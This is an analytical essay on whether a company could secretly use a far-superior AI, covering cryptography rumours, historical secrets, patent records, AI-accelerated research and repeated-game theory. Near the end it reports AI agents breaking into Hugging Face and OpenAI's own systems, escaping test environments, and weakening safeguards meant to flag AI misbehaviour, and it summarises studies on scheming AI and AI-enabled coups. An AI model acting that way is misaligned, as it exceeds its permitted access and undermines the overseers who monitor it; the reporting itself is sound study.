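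Outsiders had worked out that something was coming, but many were wrong about what it was. *Anthropic Preparing Announcement About Its Encryption Discovery* (Tangermann, 2026) recounts that Elon Musk said he had heard from a "few people" that an AI lab could break RSA-2048. *Anthropic Cryptography Bombshell Revealed to Be ‘Nothingburger’ in a Good Way* (Pearl, 2026) describes other people on social media warning that anyone might soon be able to impersonate any website. The cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi was right when he said he had seen a "very significant" result that did not concern RSA.

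### The discoveries that officials would not describe

The rumours may not have been entirely about the lattice papers. On 2 December the NSA, the US agency that breaks codes and protects classified systems, disclosed in a joint statement with two other government bodies that American AI companies had reported discoveries affecting the security of "some cryptography currently in use". They said the discoveries did not pose an immediate and widespread threat. On the same day the NSA told the operators of the government's most sensitive networks to speed up their switch to quantum-resistant encryption. In Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, Edoardo Persichetti, a mathematician who studies cryptography, called such a warning "quite rare".

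At first it was unclear whether the agencies meant Anthropic's papers. The next day, Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said they did not. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, quotes him as saying that the discovery was new and valid, concerned other algorithms, and was "not in the same ballpark" as the published work. His agency had heard about it from the United States through classified channels. He would not name the algorithms or say whether the threat involved quantum computers, and he referred questions about who had made the discovery to the NSA.

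The official reaction therefore revealed that a discovery existed, but not what it was. Experts tried to identify it, and *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects their views as of 4 December.

| Person | Basis | View |
|---|---|---|
| Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library | The algorithms the NSA told operators to remove | Possibly an attack by ordinary computers on common 256-bit elliptic curves |
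| Bruce Schneier, a security expert | A source he considered reliable | One such curve, P-256, was "broken", which can mean less to cryptographers than to others |
| Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare | A briefing for his company | People should assume that RSA and elliptic curves are both affected |
| Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA | The public statements | People are reading too much into them |

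Elliptic-curve cryptography is the main alternative to RSA in today's web encryption. Valsorda and Schneier point to the same part of it, but the NSA's list is weaker evidence than it looks. Matishak and Martin (2026) note in *Feds* that none of the listed algorithms had been approved for the government's most sensitive systems. The agency could have told operators to remove them even if nobody had discovered anything. The agency also suggested larger versions of established algorithms, such as 3,072-bit RSA, as a stopgap, which would be unlikely if it thought those algorithms had already failed.

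In this episode, the AI companies told the government about the discoveries, and the public learned of them because officials wanted other people to act. Outsiders did not catch a company with a secret, and there would have been no warning if a company had told nobody.

The company might still have wanted to protect its own data by changing its encryption, and outsiders can often see such a change. But Martin reports that about 70% of browser traffic reaching Cloudflare already uses one of the new encryption standards, so one more company switching would have looked like routine security maintenance.

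Soghoian also asks whether the NSA already knew about these weaknesses and was using them. Only people with access to classified information can answer that, but at least one intelligence agency has kept a major cryptographic discovery secret for a long time.

### Four older secrets

In four well-documented cases from the twentieth and early twenty-first centuries, people had knowledge that outsiders lacked. Outsiders took anywhere from days to decades to understand what they were seeing.

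| Case | Secret knowledge existed by | Outsiders noticed something odd | Outsiders learned the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public-key cryptography at GCHQ | 1970 | Rumours by the early 1980s | 1997 |
| Design of the DES cipher | 1974 | 1975–76 | 1990–94 |
| Flame malware | 2010 | May 2012 | June 2012 |
| Secret work on nuclear fission | 1940 | Early 1942 | Guessed in 1942, public in 1945 |

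**GCHQ.** Until the 1970s, people who wanted to communicate in code first had to share a secret key. In 1970 James Ellis, who worked for Britain's signals intelligence agency GCHQ, showed that this was unnecessary in principle. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973 that was essentially RSA, and Malcolm Williamson soon found another. Computers were then too slow for the methods to be attractive, and as far as the public record shows, GCHQ made little use of them.

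The American researchers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea in 1976, and three researchers at MIT published RSA the following year. Their success did not expose GCHQ, because finding something yourself gives you no reason to think somebody else found it first. Diffie later heard a rumour and visited Ellis in 1982, but Ellis revealed very little. The public learned of the discovery only when GCHQ chose to publish the story in December 1997, a few weeks after Ellis died. The agency had barely used the discovery, so it had produced no output for anyone to notice.

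IBM designed the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher that the US government adopted in 1977. Unlike GCHQ's discovery, it was open to inspection. It relied on eight tables, called S-boxes, to scramble small groups of bits. IBM and the NSA would not fully explain how they had chosen the tables. Hellman and other researchers found patterns in them that looked deliberate, and many people suspected that the NSA had planted a weakness. The suspicion was reasonable, because the agency had also favoured a key short enough to make the cipher easier to break by trying every possible key.

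In 1990 the Israeli cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published an attack called differential cryptanalysis. The attacker encrypts many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way, then looks for differences in the results that occur more often than chance would produce, which give clues about the key. DES turned out to resist the attack far better than similar ciphers did, and small changes to its tables would have made it much weaker. In 1994 Don Coppersmith, who had worked on the design at IBM, confirmed that the team had known about the attack by 1974. The team had kept quiet at the NSA's request, because explaining the tables would have taught people how to attack other ciphers.

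Outsiders noticed the anomaly almost immediately but mistook a defence for sabotage. They could not recognize the secret knowledge in the tables until they had discovered it themselves. Something similar could happen if a superhuman AI designed a chip or a program. Experts might see that part of it was strange but be unable to tell whether it was a mistake, a trick or an advance.

Once outsiders had caught up, they could also see the limits of what the designers had known. In 1993, Mitsuru Matsui published linear cryptanalysis, a different method that works somewhat better against DES and that the designers had apparently not prepared for.

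In May 2012 security researchers announced that they had found Flame, an unusually elaborate spying program, on computers in the Middle East, most of them in Iran. Flame could spread by posing as a genuine Windows update. Its makers did this by exploiting MD5, an old method of computing a short fingerprint for a file. They created two different certificates with the same fingerprint, so Microsoft's signature on the harmless one was also valid for the one they wanted.

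Researchers had published ways of doing this several years earlier. But when Marc Stevens, a Dutch cryptographer who had helped develop them, examined the certificate, he found traces of an unpublished variant. The makers had evidently done their own advanced mathematics. His institute announced this within about ten days of the first reports on Flame.

Someone who only reads intercepted messages leaves nothing behind, but Flame's makers had to leave their forged certificate on the computers they attacked, where an expert could study it. Even so, the certificate was more than two years old when researchers found it. They understood it quickly because they already knew a closely related method, an advantage DES's critics in the 1970s did not have.

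The mathematics used in Flame showed that its makers were very skilled but didn't identify them. In June 2012, *The Washington Post* reported that the United States and Israel had developed Flame, but its evidence came from unnamed officials.

Georgy Flyorov was a Soviet physicist who had helped to discover that uranium atoms sometimes split without any outside trigger. In early 1942, while serving in the air force, he looked through foreign journals in a library for reactions to the discovery. He found that leading Western physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He concluded that the work had become secret, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge the Soviet Union to build an atomic bomb. American physicists had in fact been withholding papers on fission since 1940.

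Silence can be an anomaly like any other if observers know how much publication to expect. Suppose papers on a subject appear independently at an average rate of *r* a month. The chance of seeing none for *t* months is then

P(no papers) = e^(−*rt*)

A review by the physicist Louis Turner in January 1940 covered about 100 papers on fission from the first year after its discovery, or about eight a month. At that rate, the chance of no papers appearing in a given month would be about 1 in 4,000, and a quarter without any would be practically impossible.

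Chance therefore could not plausibly explain the drop in fission papers that Flyorov noticed, but secrecy was not the only other possible explanation. The war had moved many physicists to work on radar and other weapons, which would also have reduced the number of papers. Flyorov guessed correctly that the research had become secret, but he could not tell from the missing papers how far it had got or whether a bomb was possible. Soviet spies had been reporting on the British project since 1941, so his letter was only one of the reasons the Soviet Union restarted its own research later in 1942.

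In a modern example, Soghoian reports that academic cryptographers were largely silent about the unpublished discoveries during the week after the lattice papers, although they would normally have plenty to say about a threat to encryption. Soghoian believes that those who know the details have promised secrecy and could lose access to further information if they spoke. But cryptographers who know nothing may also stay silent, so any one cryptographer's silence is weak evidence that they know the details.

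The method would work poorly on an AI company's own research. Companies have never published everything they do, so outsiders have no steady publication rate to compare against, as there was for the fission papers. If OpenAI published another 700 manuscripts and none of them concerned factoring large numbers, its model might have solved the problem in secret, failed to solve it, or never tried.

### What a patent makes public

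Patents force a company to publish technical details in return for legal protection. A patent lets its owner stop others from making, using or selling an invention, generally for 20 years from the date of filing. The process usually goes like this:

1. The company files an application that names the inventors and explains the invention well enough for a skilled person in the field to make and use it. In the United States it can begin with a provisional application, which the patent office does not publish, and file the full version within 12 months.
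2. The patent office keeps the application confidential until 18 months after the first filing date, then publishes it. Most other countries have the same rule.
3. A company that wants protection only in the United States can ask the office not to publish. It must certify that it has not filed, and will not file, in a country that publishes at 18 months.
4. Examiners decide whether the invention is new and not obvious. If they grant the patent, the office publishes it, even if the company opted out of earlier publication. This often takes more than two years. If the company opted out and then gives up before the grant, the public may never see the application.

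The government can also order that an invention be kept secret if it thinks publication would harm national security. About 6,000 such orders have been in force in recent years. An AI company that tried to patent a new way of breaking codes might well receive one.

Many discoveries don't qualify for a patent. Nobody can patent a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, for example, although inventors can sometimes patent a practical system that uses mathematics, as MIT did with RSA.

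The law also requires a human inventor. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler tested this by naming an AI system called DABUS as the inventor on two patent applications, and a US appeals court ruled against him in *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022). The UK Supreme Court also ruled against him in 2023.

Companies can still patent inventions they made with AI's help. In November 2025 the US Patent and Trademark Office replaced its earlier guidance on the subject. It now treats AI as a tool, like laboratory equipment, and asks whether a person conceived the invention, which requires having had a definite idea of the complete, working invention.

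A company with a very capable secret model could have trouble truthfully naming an inventor on its patents. If an engineer asks the model for a better battery and receives a finished design, the AI seems to have had the idea, not the engineer. The company could still name the engineer, and the examiner would probably accept it, since the patent office normally presumes that applicants have named the right people. But the engineer would have to sign a declaration of inventorship, and making a deliberately false one is a crime.

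The risk of exposure is greatest if the patent proves valuable. When a company sues a competitor for infringement, the competitor's lawyers can demand research records and question the inventor under oath. They have a strong reason to look for signs that an AI made the invention, because a court can strike down a patent if no human conceived the invention. A company with a secret AI might therefore hesitate to enforce some of its patents.

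Trade secrecy avoids most of these difficulties. The law protects valuable information from theft as long as its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. The owner does not have to register it, publish it or name an inventor, and the protection has no fixed end. However, the law does not stop someone else from making the same discovery or working it out by taking a product apart. Secrecy therefore suits a cheaper manufacturing process better than a drug, whose structure a competent chemist can determine.

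The company has to choose fairly early between patenting an invention and keeping it secret. US law generally denies a patent on an invention that its owner has been selling for more than a year, even if buyers could not see how it worked. A company that keeps an invention secret also risks seeing a rival patent it, much as MIT patented RSA four years after Cocks found the same method. US law lets the company keep using the invention if it was already doing so commercially at least a year before the rival filed, but the company can't stop the rival from using it too. If competitors' models are only months behind, one of them may well make a similar discovery.

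### How late an unusual patent record would appear

If a company secretly used an AI that invented far more than people could, its patents would cover too many inventions for its number of inventors, in too many fields. For example, a company's 30 researchers might normally file about 15 applications a year, but file 60 with the AI, on subjects from batteries to surgical tools. If the normal number varied only by chance, its standard deviation would be about 4, so 60 would be more than 11 standard deviations above the usual number.

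A large company would be harder to catch through its patent count. Samsung received more than 6,000 US patents in 2024, and another 45 would have added less than 1%. A company may also file more patents because it has hired new lawyers or expects a lawsuit. As ordinary AI tools improve, filings may rise across whole industries, raising the baseline against which any one company is compared.

Even the small company's record would take years to become visible. Suppose it starts using the AI in January 2027 and files its first patent application that April.

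| Event | Approximate date | Time since the company began using the AI |
|---|---|---|
| First application filed | April 2027 | 3 months |
| First application published | October 2028 | 21 months |
| All applications from the first year of filing published | October 2029 | 33 months |

One published application would probably not raise suspicion, so outsiders might need the full 33 months to see the pattern. They would wait longer if the company opted out of publication, and would never see the inventions it kept as trade secrets. If rivals caught up with the secret model in 6 to 12 months, they would have had equally good AI for about two years by the time outsiders saw the pattern. The company's first patent, if granted, would last until 2047.

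## Uses that leave no product: AI research and advice

A company could also use a secret AI only to improve its own AI and to advise its managers. Outsiders would then have no new product, publication or patent to examine. These may be the most valuable uses, which makes them the most serious problem for the claim that using a secret AI exposes it.

### The lead from four months of faster research

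Suppose two companies start level, and one secretly has an AI that triples the speed of its research. In four months this company makes as much progress as it would normally make in 12. Its rival makes four months of progress, so the first company is now eight months ahead. More generally, if one company works at *a* times normal speed and its rival at *b* times normal speed for *t* months, the lead in months of normal progress is

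lead = (*a* − *b*) × *t*

A listed company would publish at most two sets of quarterly accounts in those four months. They would probably show nothing odd, because a better AI brings in no income until the company uses it for something else.

The example assumes that the rival doesn't speed up and that the company's research stays exactly three times as fast. The lead changes a lot without those assumptions.

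| Situation over four months | First company's progress | Rival's progress | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 12 months | 4 months | 8 months |
| The rival's own AI doubles its speed | 12 months | 8 months | 4 months |
| Improvements get harder to find, and the monthly speed falls from 3 to 2.5, 2 and 1.5 | 9 months | 4 months | 5 months |
| Each better AI speeds up research further, and the monthly speed rises from 3 to 4, 5 and 6 | 18 months | 4 months | 14 months |

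The example also assumes that a shortage of computing power doesn't hold the research back. AI companies need computing power to train models and test ideas, and an AI that thinks faster does not provide more of it.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) used a simple model to estimate how much this matters. Progress comes partly from training with more computing power and partly from better algorithms, which use that power more efficiently. Researchers speed up only the algorithms. Cotra estimated that algorithms would have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall rate of progress, which is consistent with algorithms normally providing between half and two-thirds of all progress.

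Better algorithms in turn require both researchers' work and experiments. Cotra treated the two as equally important:

speed of algorithmic progress = √(speed of researchers' work × computing power for experiments)

If computing power for experiments grows no faster than before, researchers have to work nine times as fast to make algorithms improve three times as fast. The following figures apply the same assumptions to other speeds.

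| Overall progress | Algorithms | Researchers' work |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times as fast | 1.6 to 1.8 times | about 3 times |
| 2 times as fast | 2.5 to 3 times | 6 to 9 times |
| 3 times as fast | 4 to 5 times | 16 to 25 times |

The tripling in the original example is therefore a demanding assumption. It would be like giving every researcher 16 to 25 days for each day that passed outside the company. Hiring more people would not have the same effect, because a team of ten rarely does ten times as much useful work as one person.

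Those figures apply only at the start, because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Cotra thought that after several months of acceleration, researchers might have to work about ten times as fast just to keep overall progress at double its old rate. A superhuman AI could conceivably speed up their work much more, but computing power would still limit the benefit. In this model, making researchers' work 100 times as fast would make algorithmic progress 10 times as fast and overall progress 5.5 to 7 times as fast.

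### How much AI speeds up AI research now

The most thorough outside measurement is METR's assessment of Anthropic, published in November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes eleven weeks of work, about fifteen staff interviews, and a review of internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. It would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

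METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many test results. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4. The 1.4 figure could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to tests than other companies do.

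Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training computing power did not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. It also found no bottleneck that would obviously prevent further acceleration over the next year, but much of its evidence came from tasks with clear answers, which may be a poor guide to messier work.

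Anthropic's staff reported a larger effect on their own work, a factor of about 12. This is close to Cotra's estimate of ten, but such reports are weak evidence. METR (2026) had criticized a staff survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report for its small sample, framing and coarse questions, and noted that people have trouble estimating how much AI speeds them up.

Counting code can overstate research progress. If a researcher spends half the day writing code and half on other work, and every result needs both, instant coding would only double the number of results. Kwa, a METR researcher, used a similar argument to explain why a large rise in Anthropic's code output need not mean an equally large rise in research, though some colleagues disagreed with the assumptions.

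The acceleration of Anthropic's research is also a real example of something outsiders could not measure from the company's accounts. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic judged that AI had not yet doubled the pace of its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the report, in which Anthropic gave a central estimate of just below a twofold speedup and called a higher figure, above two, plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97 times. The difference between the two versions became public because Anthropic had given evaluators access.

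If Anthropic had worked at double speed for the past year, the lead formula would put it 12 months ahead of a rival that started level and kept to the old pace. But OpenAI's best public model performs about as well as Anthropic's. Anthropic may be hiding part of its lead, but a simpler explanation is that OpenAI has sped up too.

OpenAI's figures support that explanation. *Research acceleration* (2026), which OpenAI published in September, reported that the company's research staff were using 3.1 days of AI agents' work for every day of human work. In November, OpenAI published estimates of how often agents finish research tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main results.

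| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

These tasks came from the researchers' actual work, which makes them more realistic than an artificial test but harder to compare over time, because researchers may have given the agents different kinds of tasks in October than in March. OpenAI also estimated the task lengths and used a new method for the comparison. Success rates varied with the type of work, from 79% for watching training runs for problems to 25% for writing the code that runs models for users.

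A success rate of 46% still leaves people with a lot to do. If a project had four such tasks in a row and the agent got one attempt at each, it would finish the project unaided only about 4% of the time. Agents can try again, and people can correct them. In the September figures, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up only a tiny part of what the agents produced.

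The costs would be fairly easy to overlook in a large company's accounts. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October. At that rate, 1,000 researchers would use $600 million worth in a year of 250 working days, or 6% of what OpenAI took in from customers in the third quarter alone. OpenAI's actual cost is probably lower because it doesn't pay list prices, although its heaviest users used far more than the median.

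Choosing good experiments is a separate skill from carrying them out. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measured the first skill by giving a model a fixed research problem and letting it design experiments and interpret the results. The same separate coding agent did the programming for every model, so a model could not get a high score through programming skill alone. Each run ended after 40 hours on an H100, a powerful AI chip, or 120 hours of elapsed time.

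Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each of the eight tasks, and compared the models with the best human attempt. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient, meaning it could reach the human score with less than half the experimental computing power. It also cost about a thirtieth as much per run as the experts. The best models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

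A company doing secret research could partly make up for a shortage of computing power by choosing better experiments. In Cotra's model, using experiments 2.3 times as efficiently would by itself make algorithms improve about 1.5 times as fast. However, the 2.3 estimate comes from only eight tasks and has a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. The models' final scores also showed no recent acceleration. And since anyone can buy access to Opus 5.5, a secret model would give a company an advantage only to the extent that it was better than Opus 5.5.

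TasteVal gave the models their problems, but researchers also have to decide which problems are worth studying. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) showed models 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals and asked which proposal in each pair was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other human researchers and 50% for guessing. Models may therefore be much better at designing an experiment than at choosing a research direction, although the two tests covered different fields.

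### Why good advice looks like good management

Executives already use AI for advice without arousing suspicion. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) quotes Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, telling an interviewer, "I think with AI and work with my colleagues." An executive whose AI was secretly far better than anything on sale could truthfully say the same.

Even if outsiders could tell which decisions were right, they would need a long record to spot unusually good advice. Suppose Tarn, the hypothetical software company, makes ten major decisions a year. Ordinary managers get 60% of such decisions right, while Tarn gets 75% right with its secret AI. By the square-root rule, an observer would need about 96 decisions, or nearly ten years of them, to expect a z-score of 3.

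One excellent year would be weak evidence that a company was using a secret AI. Tarn would have about a 24% chance of getting at least nine of the ten decisions right. Among 1,000 companies with ordinary managers, about 46 would do as well by luck. Some companies also have unusually good managers, so even a long run of success would not be clear evidence of an AI.

In practice, outsiders could not score the decisions at all. They would see which job applicant Tarn hired, but not how the others would have performed. If Tarn negotiated a lower price, the supplier would know that Tarn had bargained hard, but not who had planned the negotiation. In the United States, lobbyists have to report their clients, subjects and spending, but not who or what wrote their arguments.

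A company that spends $10 billion a year on computing power would save $500 million a year by negotiating prices 5% lower. But even a perfect negotiator can't get more than the other side is willing to give. If a seller would accept $80 million for a business and the buyer would otherwise have paid $90 million, a perfect negotiator could save the buyer at most $10 million.

Advice has limits in other areas too. An AI can choose only among the people who apply for a job, and a good hire may take years to affect results. It can predict how legislators will probably vote, but an election or a scandal may change their minds. Some facts, such as what a rival's directors agreed in private, may be impossible to work out from the available information. Managers may also ignore good advice. If competitors get decent advice from public models, the secret AI helps a company only to the extent that its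 advice is better.

### Whether an intelligence explosion could stay secret

If AI made AI research much faster, and each better AI sped it up further, this might lead to an *intelligence explosion*, a short period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it in every field. A company might want secrecy for the reasons Kokotajlo listed, and also to protect the model from theft and the project from a government takeover.

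Automation would make the secret easier to keep, because a small group of researchers might direct thousands of AI workers. The company could monitor everything these workers did, and they would not go home, change jobs or talk to journalists. Employees who did speak out might have trouble convincing a public that has heard many exaggerated claims about AI. One who posted that an intelligence explosion had begun would probably need documents or other evidence to be believed.

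Satellite images would show the data centres, but not whether the chips inside serve customers or do secret research. In principle, outsiders could estimate a company's total computing power, subtract what its customers need, and ask what the rest was for. But they would need to know how much computing power each public model needs and how many people use it, and companies rarely publish either figure.

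One writer who made this case in 2025 guessed that an intelligence explosion might cost $10 billion to $100 billion, though it could cost as little as $70 million or as much as $2 trillion. At the time, raising $10 billion to $100 billion without showing investors an impressive public product seemed very difficult. Anthropic's cash and short-term investments would now cover even $100 billion. The writer thought a secret explosion was somewhat unlikely, partly because staff might talk and foreign spies would probably find out.

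Two studies from 2025 describe what could follow if nobody outside noticed in time. Stix and colleagues, most of them from the AI safety organization Apollo Research, expected companies to reduce outside access to their best models because whoever automated AI research first could pull further ahead. They focused on two dangers:

- An AI used for research might be "scheming", or covertly pursuing goals of its own. It could gain access to more and more of the company's resources, and might influence the design of its successors. In this case the company's own managers would not know what their AI was doing.
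- The company might gain so much economic and political power, without outsiders noticing, that it could disrupt democratic government.

They acknowledged that the public knew very little about how companies used AI internally. Among other remedies, they proposed that a company report to selected staff and government agencies before it starts using a powerful model internally, so that oversight could begin before unusual results appeared.

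*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a paper from the research organization Forethought, considers a more extreme outcome, in which a small group uses AI to seize control of a country. One of its three main risk factors is exclusive access to superhuman skill in areas such as strategy, persuasion, cyberattack and weapons design. It estimates that by 2030 a leading company might be able to run between 1 million and 10 billion copies of an AI that used computing power as efficiently as a human brain. An executive with sole access to those copies would have more strategic advice than any government could get from people.

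The other two risk factors concern loyalty. Leaders normally depend on soldiers and officials who can refuse to take part in a coup, but AI systems that replaced these people might obey one person. The head of an AI company might also be able to make its systems secretly loyal to him or her, and those systems could pass the loyalty on to the next generation they helped design. Davidson and colleagues stressed that such a coup would require AI far more capable than what existed in 2025, and that some routes to one would also require governments and armies to rely on AI.

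### Money, rivals and outward action

One objection to these scenarios is that a company needs visible income to pay for secret research. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, describes a cycle in which revenue pays for computing power, which produces better models and more revenue. The combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. A company that stopped selling AI would lose this revenue and eventually have less computing power than its rivals.

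This makes total secrecy difficult for a small company with no products. It is a much weaker obstacle for OpenAI or Anthropic, which can sell one model while using a better one for research. Their visible income would also help hide the research, because investors already expect them to spend enormous sums on computing power.

Competition is a stronger objection, at least for now. Rivals have similar models and hire from the same group of researchers, and Todd notes that competition from open models tends to hold prices below what AI is worth to its users. If two companies both triple their research speed, neither gains a lead. But competition only has this effect while the companies stay close. A few months' head start could become a large lead if research speed keeps rising, as in the last row of the table of leads.

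A third objection is that a better AI doesn't give its owner money or political power until somebody acts on what it produces. The company has to trade, launch a product, win a contract or persuade an official. Even the coups that Davidson and colleagues imagine require somebody to take control of armed forces or government institutions, which people would notice.

The need to act gives outsiders a chance to respond, but that chance may come late. Taking extra profit each quarter leaves a growing record, but a company that spends a year improving its AI may leave almost none until it acts. By then its AI could be much stronger than anything its opponents have. The square-root limit would not have restrained it, because that limit applies only to gains that appear in the results outsiders watch. The objection is still a good one against a company that wants ordinary profits, because it would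 have to sell something and wait for customers to pay.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Secret research can also come to light by accident. In July 2026, while OpenAI was evaluating the cybersecurity skills of AI agents, some of them broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Because the break-in affected another company, OpenAI could not treat it as purely internal. METR independently investigated how the agents had behaved, reasoned and worked together, and OpenAI published its own findings along with steps to strengthen its security and monitoring.

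People outside OpenAI learned from the incident that its unreleased models could break into a real company's systems. Nothing in OpenAI's revenue or products had shown this. The incident also revealed that OpenAI's controls were weaker than it had thought, which an unusually good product would not have done.

On 20 July, after discovering that agents had also compromised its own research systems, OpenAI shut down part of the system it used for training. It then paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. On 7 August it found preliminary evidence that Astra, which it had not yet released, might have reached the "critical" level of cyber ability in its safety policy. It published this finding a month later.

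The restrictions that followed slowed work on Astra more than they slowed research as a whole. In the week after 7 August, the computing power OpenAI devoted to one type of training for Astra-class models fell by 59%. About 85% of the freed computing power went to other models.

Investigations can also continue for months. EconoTimes reports that California sued OpenAI in November over at least 80 incidents in which agents escaped from test environments. A lawsuit can force a company to hand over records that outsiders would otherwise never see. In October, OpenAI disclosed that two agents doing internal coding work had weakened safeguards meant to flag bad behaviour by AI, so accidents also happen outside cybersecurity tests.

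The break-in revealed much about the agents' hacking ability but little about how well they could do research or advise a chief executive. An AI that only gives advice and has no access to outside systems would also have fewer opportunities to cause such an incident. For AI research, the risk grows with the number of agents and the time they spend working. If a company had a 5% chance each month of an accident that exposed its AI, the chance would be about 19% over four months and 71% over two years. A short period of secret research would therefore be much more likely to escape notice than a long one.

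## How much of a secret advantage to use

The original dilemma leaves out the option of using a secret AI only a little. Anyone who knows something an opponent doesn't can use that knowledge fully, partly or not at all. Gilpin and Sandholm (2008), in *Solving two-person zero-sum repeated games of incomplete information*, described this choice as weighing a short-term gain against a long-term advantage in information.

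The mathematicians Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler worked out how much of a secret to use. Sorin's *Reviews and Comments* traces their theory to reports they and their colleagues wrote between 1966 and 1968 for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. A government in arms talks knows things about its own weapons that the other side can only guess from its behaviour. The reports were very hard to obtain until Aumann and Maschler published them as a book in 1995.

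### The value of ignoring a secret

The basic model works like this:

1. Chance picks one of two games, A or B, with probability *p* of picking A. Player 1 learns which game it is, but player 2 knows only *p*.
2. The players choose their moves at the same time. The game is zero-sum, so whatever player 1 wins, player 2 loses.
3. Both players see the moves but not the payoffs. They then play the same game again, for a very large number of rounds.

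Player 1 could ignore the secret and play as if they knew only *p*. This way, player 1 can guarantee an average of up to *u*(*p*) per round.

If player 1 uses the secret, the moves will differ between A and B, so player 2 can learn from them. Suppose player 2 starts out thinking that A has a probability of 1/2. Player 1's moves might raise this belief to 3/4 or lower it to 1/4. But the possible new beliefs, weighted by how likely each is, must average out to the old one. Player 1 can choose how far to spread them, and afterwards can earn whatever *u* is worth at the new belief. The best possible result is

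cav *u*(*p*) = the largest value of λ*u*(*p₁*) + (1 − λ)*u*(*p₂*), where λ*p₁* + (1 − λ)*p₂* = *p* and λ is between 0 and 1

The concave envelope of *u*, written cav *u*, is the line a string would follow if pulled tight over the top of *u*'s graph. Aumann and Maschler proved that cav *u*(*p*) is the value per round of the long game.

Player 1 can't do better because player 2's belief can't keep changing forever. Once it settles, the moves no longer reveal anything, which in this model means that player 1 has stopped using the secret. Sorin notes that in a game of *n* rounds, player 1 can beat cav *u*(*p*) by at most *C*/√*n* a round, where *C* depends only on the game. The total excess is therefore at most *C*√*n*, a bound that grows with time as the square-root limit on unnoticed profit does.

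### Three games with different answers

*Repeated Games with Incomplete Information* (Renault, 2008) works through three games in which A and B are equally likely. The numbers are player 1's long-run average winnings per round.

| *u*(*p*) | Ignore the secret | Reveal it completely | Best strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| *p*(1 − *p*) | 1/4 | 0 | Never use it: 1/4 |
| −*p*(1 − *p*) | −1/4 | 0 | Use it fully: 0 |
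| Peaks of 1 at *p* = 1/4 and *p* = 3/4 | 0 | 0 | Use it partly: 1 |

In the game where the secret should never be used, player 1 picks Top or Bottom and player 2 picks Left or Right. Player 1 wins 1 if the choices are Top and Left in A, or Bottom and Right in B, and wins nothing otherwise. If player 1 ignores the secret and picks Top with probability 1 − *p*, player 1 earns *p*(1 − *p*) on average whatever player 2 does.

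Player 1 could instead always pick Top in A and Bottom in B. That earns 1/2 in the first round, but player 2 then knows which game it is and never loses again. Even a hint would hurt player 1, who could earn only 3/16 a round once player 2's belief moved to 3/4 or 1/4. Player 1 should therefore behave as if there were no secret, and earns what an uninformed player would. This is the game that the original dilemma describes.

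The secret is worth using fully in a game where player 1 can lose but never gain. In A, player 1 loses 1 if they pick Bottom and player 2 picks Right. In B, they lose 1 if they pick Top and player 2 picks Left. A player 1 who ignores the secret loses 1/4 a round on average, but one who picks Top in A and Bottom in B never loses. Player 2 learns the secret from the first move but can't use it to make player 1 lose.

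The game that rewards partial use gives player 2 a third option, Middle. Player 1's winnings are:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 4 in A, 0 in B | 0 in A, 4 in B | 2 in A, −2 in B |
| Bottom | 4 in A, 0 in B | 0 in A, 4 in B | −2 in A, 2 in B |

If player 2 knows which game it is, they can lose nothing by playing Middle in A or Left in B. If they don't know, they can play Right and lose nothing on average. So player 1 earns nothing by either revealing the secret or ignoring it.

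Player 1 can do better by giving player 2 an unreliable hint. In A, player 1 picks Top with probability 3/4 and Bottom with probability 1/4. In B, these probabilities are reversed. Player 1 then repeats the chosen move in every round. When player 2 sees Top, Bayes' rule gives a 3/4 chance that the game is A. Against Top, player 2 loses an average of 3 by playing Left and 1 by playing Middle or Right. Player 2 has learned too much for Right to be safe but not enough to rely on Middle, so player 1 wins an average of at least 1 a round.

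Kyle's informed trader, who lets the price reveal the information gradually, also makes partial use of a secret.

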